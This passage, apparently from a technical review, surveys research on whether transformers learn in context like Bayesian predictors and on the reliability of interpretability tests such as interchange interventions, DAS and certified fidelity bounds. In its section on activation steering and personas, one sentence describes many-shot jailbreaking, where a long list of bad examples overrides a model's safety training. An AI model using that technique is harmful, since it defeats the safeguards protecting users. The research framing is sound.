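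The new predictions are better evidence. The formula predicts that, with the number of tasks fixed, the relative distance follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$, and that behaviour changes fastest where the two predictors have equal weight. Both predictions held. The time to the crossover should also grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. It did so up to 512 tasks, which took a run of 10 million steps, although the last two crossovers departed from the predicted curve because progress toward memorising had slowed. Wider networks also memorised more, which appeared in the fits as a smaller complexity penalty $\beta$. Raventós and colleagues had similarly found that more width or depth raised the threshold for generalising in their smaller transformers.

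The two groups disagree about what happens above that threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that the distance between the transformer's predictions and those of ridge regression shrinks with more training. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the distance to the memorising predictor shrinks faster, so the relative distance moves toward memorising. They think every network would eventually start to move away from ridge regression, but this is an extrapolation.

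The researchers also list several limits. The tasks have only two plausible predictors, and the fits cover only sequences from the training tasks. The surrogate doesn't apply at the very start of training, when the network resembles neither predictor. File size is a crude measure of complexity, and in three classification settings the researchers had to multiply the size of the generalising predictor's code by five to get a good fit. Transformers trained at a constant learning rate also stopped short of the full memorisation that the formula predicts. Lowering the rate during training helped in some runs but not others. On regression, it worked when the rate took 500 steps to reach its peak but failed when it took 5,000.

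Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that whether a transformer's learning from its input counts as Bayesian depends on the assumptions. If the prior can be chosen freely, many different predictors qualify as Bayesian, so we learn little about a network from that label alone. This surrogate is informative because three numbers predict many outputs, including some that were not used in the fit.

### Different beliefs, same prediction

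A close match between predictions may not determine the network's belief. Suppose one observer is certain that a coin is fair, while another thinks its probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Both forecast heads with probability 0.5. The forecast for the next flip depends only on the average probability of heads under the observer's belief, so even a KL divergence of zero on that forecast can't distinguish the two beliefs.

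*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) objects that the earlier comparisons can miss differences in belief, and illustrates this with regression. The hidden vector has two numbers, and the only observation is that the input (1, 1) gave the output 1, so the numbers add up to about 1. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior is a single cluster centred on (0.5, 0.5). A spike-and-slab prior gives each number a substantial chance of being zero, so its posterior has one cluster near (1, 0) and another near (0, 1), but the mean is still (0.5, 0.5). For the input (1, −1), both posteriors give an average prediction of 0, although the Gaussian posterior predicts outputs around 0 and the spike-and-slab posterior predicts outputs near 1 or −1. Raventós and colleagues compared average predictions, so their measure would not distinguish these two posteriors.

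Predicting more than one flip ahead distinguishes such beliefs. The observer who is certain that the coin is fair gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.25. The other, who considers biases of 0.8 and 0.2 equally likely, gives it 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34, because a first head would make the 0.8 bias more likely.

### Recovering a belief from the network's own continuations

Predictive Monte Carlo, a method from Bayesian statistics, extends this idea to long continuations. Aswadi and colleagues applied it to transformers in two steps:

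1. Give the transformer some coin flips and let it generate many more, drawing each flip from its own forecast and adding it to the sequence.
2. Calculate the share of heads in the completed sequence. This counts as one draw from the transformer's belief about the bias.

Repeating the steps many times gives an approximate posterior. Starting from an empty sequence gives the prior.

In the two-coin example, a memorising transformer that has read heads-heads-tails would settle near 80% heads in about four fifths of its continuations and near 20% in the rest. A generalising transformer's continuations would have shares of heads spread over the whole range, averaging 60%. Aswadi and colleagues first tried the method on a transformer trained on coins with every possible bias. After 5 heads and 27 tails, the recovered posterior closely followed the exact one, which has a mean of 6/34, or about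 0.18. The recovered prior was close to the correct one, which is uniform.

Other tasks need a different calculation in the second step. For regression, the researchers supply new random inputs, let the transformer generate the outputs, and fit a line to all the pairs. For Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before, they count how often each transition between states occurs.

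The method confirmed the main earlier findings on urns, regression and Markov chains. When the transformers had trained on only four or eight tasks, the recovered priors matched the training tasks, and the posteriors on familiar kinds of sequences matched the memorising predictor's. With more tasks, the posteriors moved toward the generalising predictor's. With intermediate numbers of tasks, they approached the generalising predictor's early in training and later moved away. In one case, on urn sequences of 16 balls, the posteriors showed a shift toward generalising that the usual comparison of next-ball predictions did not.

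In one regression experiment, a transformer trained on eight tasks was given eight pairs from an unfamiliar task. The recovered posterior resembled neither the memorising predictor's nor the generalising predictor's. The transformer may have been using a third posterior, or the method may have failed.

Predictive Monte Carlo is valid only if the transformer's own continuations behave like data from a Bayesian model. For coins, urns and regression, the order of the data must not matter, at least in the long run. Otherwise the share of heads may never settle, or may settle on a value that doesn't represent a belief. Aswadi and colleagues did not verify these conditions. Related checks gave encouraging results on a small coin-flip transformer, but were inconclusive on TabPFN, a transformer that predicts from tables of data, because they needed so much sampling. When the recovered posterior matches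 a known one, the match suggests that the method worked. Researchers therefore have less reason to trust the method when they don't already know the posterior, which is when it would tell them something new.

The method also can't distinguish the counter from the lookup network in the infection example, because it uses only outputs.

### Four predictors and their attention patterns

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, connected Bayesian predictors to the network's internal computation. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains. They compared the outputs with four predictors, which either memorise or generalise and use either single-state or pair statistics. Single-state statistics are how often each state occurs in the sequence, and pair statistics are how often one state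 follows another. For example, the generalising pair predictor predicts the next state from how often each state followed the current one earlier in the sequence. The memorising pair predictor uses the same pair statistics to infer which training chain produced the sequence, then applies that chain's probabilities.

During training, the transformer's outputs shifted from matching one predictor to matching another, as measured by KL divergence, and its attention patterns changed at the same points. While the outputs matched a single-state predictor, the first layer spread its attention over the whole sequence. When they switched to a pair predictor, the first layer began to focus on the previous state. The second layer attended to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state when the outputs matched the generalising pair predictor, but spread its attention widely when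 they matched the memorising one. The two single-state predictors had similar attention patterns, so Gibson and colleagues told them apart by cutting connections between parts of the network one at a time and measuring the change in the output.

They also tested the memorising pair predictor, which they had first identified from the transformer's outputs, with an intervention. By their account, the second attention layer averages information about all the pairs into one vector that identifies the chain. They replaced this vector in a sequence from one chain with the vector from another chain's sequence. The transformer then predicted according to the second chain, so the surrogate passed the test. A linear probe suggested that the vector represents the posterior over the training chains rather than the pair counts.

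The experiments also offer evidence about what determines whether a transformer memorises or generalises. With fewer than about 94 chains, the transformer never adopted the generalising pair predictor. Close to 94, transformers that differed only in their random starting weights split into two groups, with some beginning to generalise early and others still not generalising after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to a race between two circuits. The threshold roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of the generalising circuit, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of the chain it was processing.

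The surrogate of Wurgaft and colleagues has a single posterior weight for each combination of number of tasks and number of training steps, so it can't describe networks that split into two groups under identical conditions. But it was fitted to other tasks, and it may still be accurate away from the thresholds where networks split.

Above 94 chains, the transformers generalised first and memorised later, and the delay grew rapidly with the number of chains. Gibson and colleagues found that the delay was roughly proportional to $(7000 - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains, so going from 3,500 chains to 5,250 would quadruple it. The formula implies that a transformer trained on more than about 7,000 chains would never memorise them. This is an extrapolation, because no finite training run can show that something never happens, but it supports the lasting threshold that Raventós and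 colleagues proposed for regression.

### Testing language models without knowing their prior

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that works for any prior, because nobody knows what prior a large language model has for a list of coin flips. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor must have the martingale property, which means that generating extra data from its own forecasts doesn't change its prediction on average.

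After heads-heads-tails, the generalising predictor forecasts heads with probability 0.6. Another head would raise this to 4/6, and a tail would lower it to 3/6. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before. The memorising predictor's average also matches its current forecast, with 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68. A model that predicts streaks will continue might move to 0.75 after a head and 0.5 after a tail. Its average would be 0.65 instead of 0.6, although it has received no new information about the coin.

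Falck and colleagues tested the language models Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model data from a simple random process, let it generate more, and checked whether the averages drifted further than those of a reference Bayesian model.

| Data | Given, then generated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50, then 25 | Most models passed, but GPT-4 failed for two of three biases |
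| Coin flips | 50, then 100 | More frequent failures |
| Gaussian numbers | 100, then 50 | Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80, then 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

Another test measured whether the models' uncertainty about a fair coin shrank at the Bayesian rate as they were given more flips. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 were closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had been given few flips.

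Falck and colleagues conclude that these models' learning from examples is not Bayesian. Failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than the others because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step will do so in 22% of continuations of length 25 and 63% of those of length 100. The researchers limited the length of the continuations and removed outliers for this reason. They also suggest that later training to follow instructions might explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coin flips. The test assumes that order carries no information, but in ordinary text it usually does, so a model might reasonably expect patterns in a list of flips. Failing the test therefore rules out only Bayesian surrogates that ignore order. It also casts doubt on using predictive Monte Carlo with language models, which requires a similar condition.

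### Examples and steering as two ways to change a belief

A surrogate can be useful even if the language model is only roughly Bayesian. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted one to Llama-3.1-8B as it took on a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, after showing it up to 128 examples of answers that fit the persona. They also steered it by adding a vector to its activations at one layer. The vector was the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, which they multiplied by a strength $m$. In their surrogate, the log-odds that the model answers in line with the persona after $N$ examples are

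$$a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The number $b$ represents the model's prior belief in the persona, steering shifts this prior by $a\,m$, and the examples supply the evidence. As in the surrogate for training, the exponent allows each additional example to count for less than the one before. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

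With made-up values of $a = 2$, $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the model needs 36 examples without steering. Steering toward the persona with strength 1 lowers this to 16, and steering away from it with the same strength raises it to 64.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers to average behaviour and tested them on steering strengths left out of the fit. The predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. Crossover points matter for safety because many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long list of bad examples in the prompt overrides a model's safety training, can take effect suddenly.

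Steering changes the network's activations, so the experiment does more than compare outputs on different prompts. A vector that merely made the model say "yes" more often would not have worked, because "yes" fits the persona for half the statements and "no" for the other half. But the results don't establish that steering changes a prior in particular. A shift in the prior and a fixed amount of extra evidence each add a constant to the log-odds, so the formula would fit equally well under either description.

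The surrogate handles only two alternatives, the persona and its absence, and Bigelow and colleagues tried only one way of constructing the steering vector. The effect of steering on the log-odds was roughly linear at moderate strengths but not at large ones. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, it had no clear effect. That model may represent the belief nonlinearly or may not represent the persona, or the method may have failed to find the right direction.

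## What a high match score proves, since 2023

DAS trains its directions to make the network behave as the surrogate predicts. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and surrogate agree, may therefore reflect this training more than the network's own computation.

### Maps that can fit any surrogate

As with the toy coin network, if each input gives a distinct activation, an unrestricted map can read any variable from the network, even one the network doesn't use.

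Swaps were supposed to solve this problem, because they test what the network does with a variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that they don't solve it if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Any algorithm then passes every swap test on any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. This is true of texts and digital images.
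2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

The paper also proves that even a transformer with random weights meets the second condition with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.

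These maps rewrite an activation vector as a new list of numbers, one of which stands for the surrogate's variable. The researcher replaces that number in the base input's list with the one from the source input's list, and the map's inverse turns the result back into an activation. In the addition example, the base is [1, 3, 5], the source is [4, 5, 6], and the surrogate's variable is the sum of the first two numbers. The proof uses a map under which each number in the list identifies the whole input. After the swap, one number identifies [4, 5, 6] and the rest identify [1, 3, 5]. No real input produces such a mixed list, so the inverse can turn it into any activation. The surrogate predicts 9 + 5 = 14, so the proof defines the inverse to return an activation that makes the network output 14, which means the map does all the adding.

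This is close to circular, because "setting the partial sum to 9" now means whatever makes the network give the surrogate's answer. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) proves a related result about causal models in general. If researchers interpret interventions circularly, every model that fits the observed data also makes valid predictions about interventions, and no experiment can refute it.

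### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps built from invertible neural networks and compared them with the linear maps used in DAS.

One experiment compared two surrogates on a small network that researchers had trained specifically to use the first surrogate's variables. The task was to decide whether P and Q are both true or Q and R are both true, where P, Q and R each record whether two objects are equal. The first surrogate computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", then checks whether either is true. The second computes "P or R", then checks whether that and Q are both true. With linear maps, the first surrogate reached an IIA of essentially 100% and the second about 75%. With flexible maps, the difference almost disappeared, so the test could no longer identify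 the algorithm that the researchers had built into the network.

Flexible maps also scored well on untrained networks. When the task was to compare two pairs of objects, a network with random weights reached an IIA above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to a shop, and Ben gave a book to", which should continue with "Ann". The surrogate has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained Pythia models of all four sizes tested, although untrained models don't meet the theorem's fifth condition. Of the trained models, only the two larger ones could do the task.

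The flexible maps failed on one surrogate, which stores an exact copy of the first object. With 1.28 million training examples, IIA stayed near 50%, even on the training data. With only 1,000 examples, the map reached 99% on those examples, which looks like memorisation. Together, these results suggest that a map of limited size can't fit every surrogate on every input, even if the theorem allows it in principle.

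### Limiting the map and changing the names

Allowing only linear maps seems to make a high IIA more trustworthy, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. In the largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, while an eight-layer flexible map scored near 100% from the start. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

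There is also evidence that networks store some variables nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss those. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes the view that the right restriction on the maps will probably vary with the task, the kind of system and the purpose of the explanation. A researcher who chooses linear maps therefore needs a reason to think that the network being studied stores the variable linearly.

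Another reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. In the Pythia experiment, the training and test sets shared no sentences, but they did share names, which the map could memorise. When the researchers tested with different names, even flexible maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100% and the linear map scored fairly high. This is the most encouraging of the results, although it comes from one task and one size of model.

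Researchers can also run the whole analysis on a random network for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotional situations. They got this result because they ran many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. The paper gives a similar example, in which probes on a BERT model with random weights predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive or negative. It recommends random networks as a standard comparison, along with less drastic ones such as networks with a single block reset or checkpoints from partway through training. For a flexible map on Pythia, this comparison would have shown that a high score isn't evidence of what the model learned in training,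 since the untrained model already scores 100%.

### Swaps that use an idle pathway

Even a linear map with a single direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping values along that direction can change a network's behaviour through a pathway that is normally dormant.

Suppose a network reports an infection when $r + 3m$ is positive. The value $r$ is 1 after a positive test and −1 after a negative one, and $m$ is 0 on every real input. A third value, $d$, always equals $r$, but no later layer uses it. The base is a positive test and the source is a negative one, so the surrogate predicts that a swap will change the answer to "not infected". The table shows what happens if the researcher leaves $r$ unchanged and swaps something else.

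| What the researcher swaps | $d$ | $m$ | $r + 3m$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | infected |
| $d$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | infected |
| $m$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | infected |
| $d$ and $m$ together | −1 | 0 | 1 | infected |
| The direction halfway between $d$ and $m$ | 0 | −1 | −2 | not infected |

The last swap passes, and so does the reverse swap. Swapping along the halfway direction spreads the difference in $d$ equally over $d$ and $m$, which gives $m$ a value it never has in normal use. DAS searches for directions along which swaps change the answer as predicted, so it could easily select this one, even though the network's normal answer depends on $r$ alone.

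Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the original definition of an illusion can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their swaps. They also argue that an explanation found with DAS still lets people predict and control the network. In the infection example, the halfway direction would work well for steering the network but would poorly explain how it normally reaches its diagnosis. A larger swap that contains the variable should work at least as well as a smaller one. Swapping $d$ and $m$ together exposes the problem because it works less well than swapping the halfway direction alone.

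A related problem can arise without a dormant pathway. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with one direction that separates "the man" from "the woman" and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. In English, gender doesn't affect verb number. But a map can join the two directions into one variable, which the paper calls a parasite feature. Replacing this variable's value in "the man next to the counter" with its value from "the woman next to the counter" changes the next verb from "is" to "are". The swap then seems to support a surrogate in which gender determines verb number.

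A rotation can do this only to a limited extent, because it can move the activation along the verb direction by at most half the distance between the two gender groups. A linear map that also stretches can move it further. The researchers used DAS with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations and found parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Testing on new sentences wouldn't necessarily reveal such a feature, because the gender direction may separate those as well. Comparing ordinary outputs would show that the surrogate is wrong in this example, since the unaltered model still writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter". A parasite that also matched the model's ordinary outputs would be much harder to detect.

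### Thousands of explanations for one small network

If two different surrogates both pass, the test hasn't shown which one describes the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how often this happens in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

The network in their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then output 1 if either is true. The researchers listed 56 such formulas that could fit in a network of this depth.

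The first search began with circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and then looked for logical steps that matched each neuron's activations. It found 85 circuits that made no errors and 45,543 consistent interpretations of them, an average of about 536 per circuit. The second search began with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its variables. With only two candidate algorithms, it found 159 maps from variables to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

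The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network.

| | 2 neurons per hidden layer | 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Median explanations, starting from circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Median explanations, starting from algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

Under 2% of the trained networks had exactly one map that passed, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

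Some of these explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two locations as two explanations, but both locations are correct if one layer copies a value from the layer before it. Two different algorithms with perfect scores are harder to reconcile, unless the network runs both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that large networks may well do this, since they often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. It recommends more targeted interventions in such cases. When many explanations fit because the data are too limited to tell them apart, it recommends restricting which explanations are allowed.

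In the XOR experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. The number of explanations fell as the researchers went from training networks on one logic gate to training them on four at once, but adding more gates made no clear difference. Language models, which have to do many things at once, may also have fewer rival explanations, but nobody has shown this.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Two surrogates that make the same predictions for every input and every intervention would be equally good for prediction and control. But the surrogates in these experiments have passed only particular tests, and their predictions may still differ for an intervention that nobody has tried.

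### Surrogates that are right on some inputs

Real networks rarely match a surrogate on every input. Removing all of the surrogate's internal variables, so that it maps inputs directly to outputs, easily improves the match but leaves a surrogate that explains nothing. It contains no hypothesis about the network's internal steps, so no swap can contradict it and it always counts as faithful.

Geiger and colleagues searched for the largest group of inputs on which every swap works in BERT. The size of this group measures how much of the data a surrogate covers, but it doesn't explain what BERT does on the remaining inputs.

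Pislar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, let the surrogate change with the input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and on 60 of 100 inputs its swaps match a surrogate that adds the first two numbers first. On another 30, they match one that adds the last two first. A combined surrogate uses the matching variables for each of those 90 inputs and has no internal variables for the other 10. The researchers define the strength of a hypothesis as the number of inputs for which the surrogate has internal variables. Greater strength usually reduces faithfulness, so they compare the strength of surrogates at the same level of faithfulness. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, combined surrogates were stronger than single ones at every level on both an arithmetic task and a logic task.

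The combination has more freedom than a single surrogate, which again risks fitting the test results. If a researcher assigns each input to whichever surrogate worked on it, the score on those inputs is bound to look good. A rule for assigning inputs, such as "the network adds the last two numbers first if they are equal", would be much better evidence if it also held on new inputs.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs by how they behave in swaps and finds groups on which the surrogate is nearly perfect. An overall IIA of 85% could mean that every input fails some of the time, or that swaps always work on 70% of inputs and succeed only half the time on the other 30%. In the second case, whatever the failing inputs have in common may show what is missing from the surrogate. Suppose the network computes "Q and either P or R", while the surrogate computes only "P and Q". The two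 agree whenever R is false, so all the failures would be on inputs where R is true, and the researcher would know to add R.

The paper reports that sorting was useful for language models of different sizes and for several kinds of swap, including DAS and replacing whole activation vectors. Repeated sorting and revision led to a better surrogate only in a toy logic task. The researcher also has to supply the task and an initial candidate surrogate.

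### How many swaps are enough

A score from a limited number of swaps is also uncertain for the ordinary statistical reason. If 90% of 200 independent swaps agree with the surrogate, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.042$$

or about 4 points either way. Swaps that reuse the same inputs are not independent, so the million ordered pairs that Geiger and colleagues made from 1,000 examples contain far less information than a million separate pairs would.

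This margin also assumes that the researcher fixed the number of swaps in advance. In practice, people look at the results as they arrive, stop when the score seems good enough, or try more swaps of the kind that just failed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives bounds that remain valid in all these cases.

The simplest bound for a fixed number of swaps $n$ makes no assumption about the true score. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the measured score is within

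$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. To allow for checking after every swap, Asiaee replaces $\delta$ with $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. These values add up to $\delta$ over all possible $n$, so the chance that the bound ever fails, at any check, is at most $\delta$. The table gives the margins in percentage points for 95% confidence.

| Swaps | Usual margin at 90% agreement | Simple bound, one check | Simple bound, any number of checks |
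|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.2 | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 9.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The last column shows that being free to look at the results early can require many more swaps. Asiaee's other method, which is based on betting, usually requires far fewer. To test the claim that at least 10% of swaps fail, a researcher starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that failures are rarer than that. With one fixed bet size, each agreement multiplies the money by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. If exactly 10% of swaps fail, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the bet is fair. The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 5%, however long the betting goes on, and a higher failure rate makes reaching it less likely. If the money does reach 20 dollars, the researcher can reject the claim at 95% confidence. With no failures, this takes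 62 swaps. Asiaee's version adjusts the size of the bet as results arrive.

A researcher who favors swaps that are likely to fail must make a further correction when estimating the failure rate. Suppose a rare kind of swap makes up 1% of the intended test and always fails, while all other swaps succeed, so the true failure rate is 1%. If the researcher draws half the swaps from the intended test and half from the rare kind, 50.5% will fail on average. Asiaee weights each result by the swap's probability in the intended test divided by its probability in the actual one. A rare swap gets a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, which brings the estimate back to 1%. The researcher must decide how to draw each swap before seeing its result, and must keep drawing some swaps from the intended test to prevent any weight from becoming too large.

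Asiaee tested the bounds on a classifier for handwritten digits, using smaller versions of the network as surrogates. One kept the 256 neurons, out of 512, whose activations varied most. When each kept neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the smaller network agreed with the original 99% of the time. The betting method needed 64 swaps to establish that agreement was at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simple bound. Agreement fell to 69% when the chance of swapping was 50%. A certificate therefore applies only to the inputs and the kind of swap that the researcher specified.

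Concentrating on likely failures didn't reduce the number of draws needed in these tests. Showing that a poor surrogate agreed less than 70% of the time took a median of 88 draws with random swaps and 118 with a method that learned from earlier failures. Certifying a good surrogate took medians of 1,217 and 3,800 draws, respectively.

A researcher who searches many locations and reports the best one also needs to correct for the search. The simplest correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of locations. With 30 locations and 200 swaps at each, this widens the simple bound for a single check from 9.6 points to 13.3. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the location using one set of swaps and measure its score using another.

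Asiaee says explicitly that the method doesn't address whether a surrogate captures the network's causal structure. In GPT-2 small, circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 attention heads all restored at least 90% of the model's preference for the right name in sentences like the one about Ann and Ben. The betting method certified each circuit within 118 tests. After about 60 swaps, it would also certify the flexible map fitted to an untrained Pythia model, as long as the specified inputs used the familiar names.

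## A Bayesian network tested by changing the network's belief, 2026

A test of a surrogate is harder to pass when the map comes from ordinary runs of the network, without training to make swaps succeed, and when the surrogate must predict numerically how two outputs will respond to one change. Mohammadpour and Franke ran such a test in September 2026, on transformers small enough for them to trace nearly the whole calculation. Their surrogate was the Bayesian network from the infection example, in which one cause has two effects, and they changed the transformer's belief about the cause.

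### Three contexts and a gap in the training data

The training data are triplets of tokens with a separator between them. Each triplet comes from one of three contexts, which are copies of the graph Y ← X → Z with different strengths p. The strength is the probability that an effect agrees with the cause, and it is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The cause is + or − with equal probability. Each context has six tokens of its own, one for each value of each variable, so the vocabulary has 19 tokens including the separator. To make a triplet, a program draws values for X, Y and Z, writes the three matching tokens and shuffles them. Nothing in a token marks it as a cause or an effect, so the transformer has to learn this from the statistics.

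The cause comes last in a third of the triplets, so the transformer has to predict it from both effects. Each effect should then shift the log-odds of the cause by λ = log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20 in the three contexts.

In one of the contexts, Mohammadpour and Franke left the cause out of the loss and hid it from attention whenever it followed both effects. The transformer still learned to predict that context's cause from a single effect, but it was never trained to predict it from both. To get the missing cases right, it has to apply what it learned in the other contexts about combining evidence. The lookup network from the opening section would have no stored answers for these cases.

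The researchers trained 45 transformers, 15 for each choice of held-out context. Each transformer has two layers with one attention head per layer, a residual stream of 16 numbers, and 4,051 parameters. From each run they kept the checkpoint whose predictions had the smallest KL divergence from the exact Bayesian predictions, so the results describe the transformers when their predictions were closest to Bayesian.

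The divergence on held-out cases was about ten times the overall average, though still far below that of a random baseline. The outputs were also consistent with the independences in the graph. Once the cause is known, flipping one effect from + to − shouldn't change the forecast for the other, and any change was within the transformers' ordinary error. Flipping the cause should move that forecast by 2p − 1, which averages 0.60 over the three contexts, and the forecast moved by 0.56.

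### How the transformers add up evidence

Every token has an embedding, the vector that enters the residual stream when the transformer reads it. After subtracting each context's average embedding, Mohammadpour and Franke split what remained into three parts:

$$\tilde e(V, v) = \alpha(V) + \beta(v) + \gamma(V, v)$$

The first part depends only on the variable (X, Y or Z), the second only on the value (+ or −), and the third on the combination. The variable part is by far the largest. The value part points in the same direction for all three variables, and the third part mostly separates the cause's values from those of the effects. The + and − tokens are also further apart in contexts with a larger p, so the embeddings already encode the strength of the evidence.

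Only one of the two attention layers is useful, the first in 31 of the transformers and the second in 14. That layer's attention pattern depends only on position, so it can't treat a cause differently from an effect. The layer comes close to averaging the tokens. Just after it, the residual stream for a pair of tokens was almost exactly the sum of an independent contribution from each token. Each contribution was 0.54 to 0.57 times its size when the token appears alone, compared with 0.5 for a true average and 1 for a sum.

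Averaging tells the transformer which variable comes next. The three variable vectors add up to zero, so the average of any two is minus half the third:

$$\frac{\alpha(Y) + \alpha(Z)}{2} = -\frac{\alpha(X)}{2}$$

After both effects, the stream therefore points away from the variable still missing. This is also true in the held-out context, where the transformers correctly predicted that a cause token would follow.

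For the values, averaging causes a problem because it doesn't distinguish one positive effect from two. If a positive effect counts as 1 and a negative one as −1, the average is 1 in both cases, and one of each gives 0. The direction in the stream that holds this average, which Mohammadpour and Franke call the belief coordinate, therefore takes only three values, while the exact log-odds take five (−2λ, −λ, 0, λ and 2λ).

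Attention tends to lose counts in this way because its weights always add up to 1. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves this for attention without positional information or a mask on later tokens. Such a layer represents "10" and "1100" identically, since both are half ones.

In these transformers, the count comes from the final LayerNorm, a version of the rescaling step omitted from the opening section's formula. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The variable part is half as long after two tokens as after one. The belief coordinate keeps its length while most of the vector around it shrinks, so dividing by the smaller σ makes the belief larger. If the variable part made up nearly the whole vector, σ would halve and the log-odds would double,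 as Bayes' rule requires. The table shows this idealised case for p = 0.8.

| Effects seen | Belief coordinate | Length of variable part | Log-odds of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 1 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Two positive | 1 | ½ | 2.77 |
| One positive, one negative | 0 | ½ | 0 |

Mohammadpour and Franke call the enlargement the accumulation gain. Normalisation produced most of it in the trained transformers. Most of the shrinkage was in the variable part, as the explanation requires.

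So these transformers store the direction and the amount of the evidence in separate places and multiply the two at the end, whereas the counter from the opening section keeps a running total in a single number. A linear probe just after attention could find the sign of the belief but not its value, because no weighted sum of a sign and a count gives all of −2λ, −λ, λ and 2λ. Someone who used only that probe might conclude that the transformer didn't distinguish one test from two.

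### One push, two outputs

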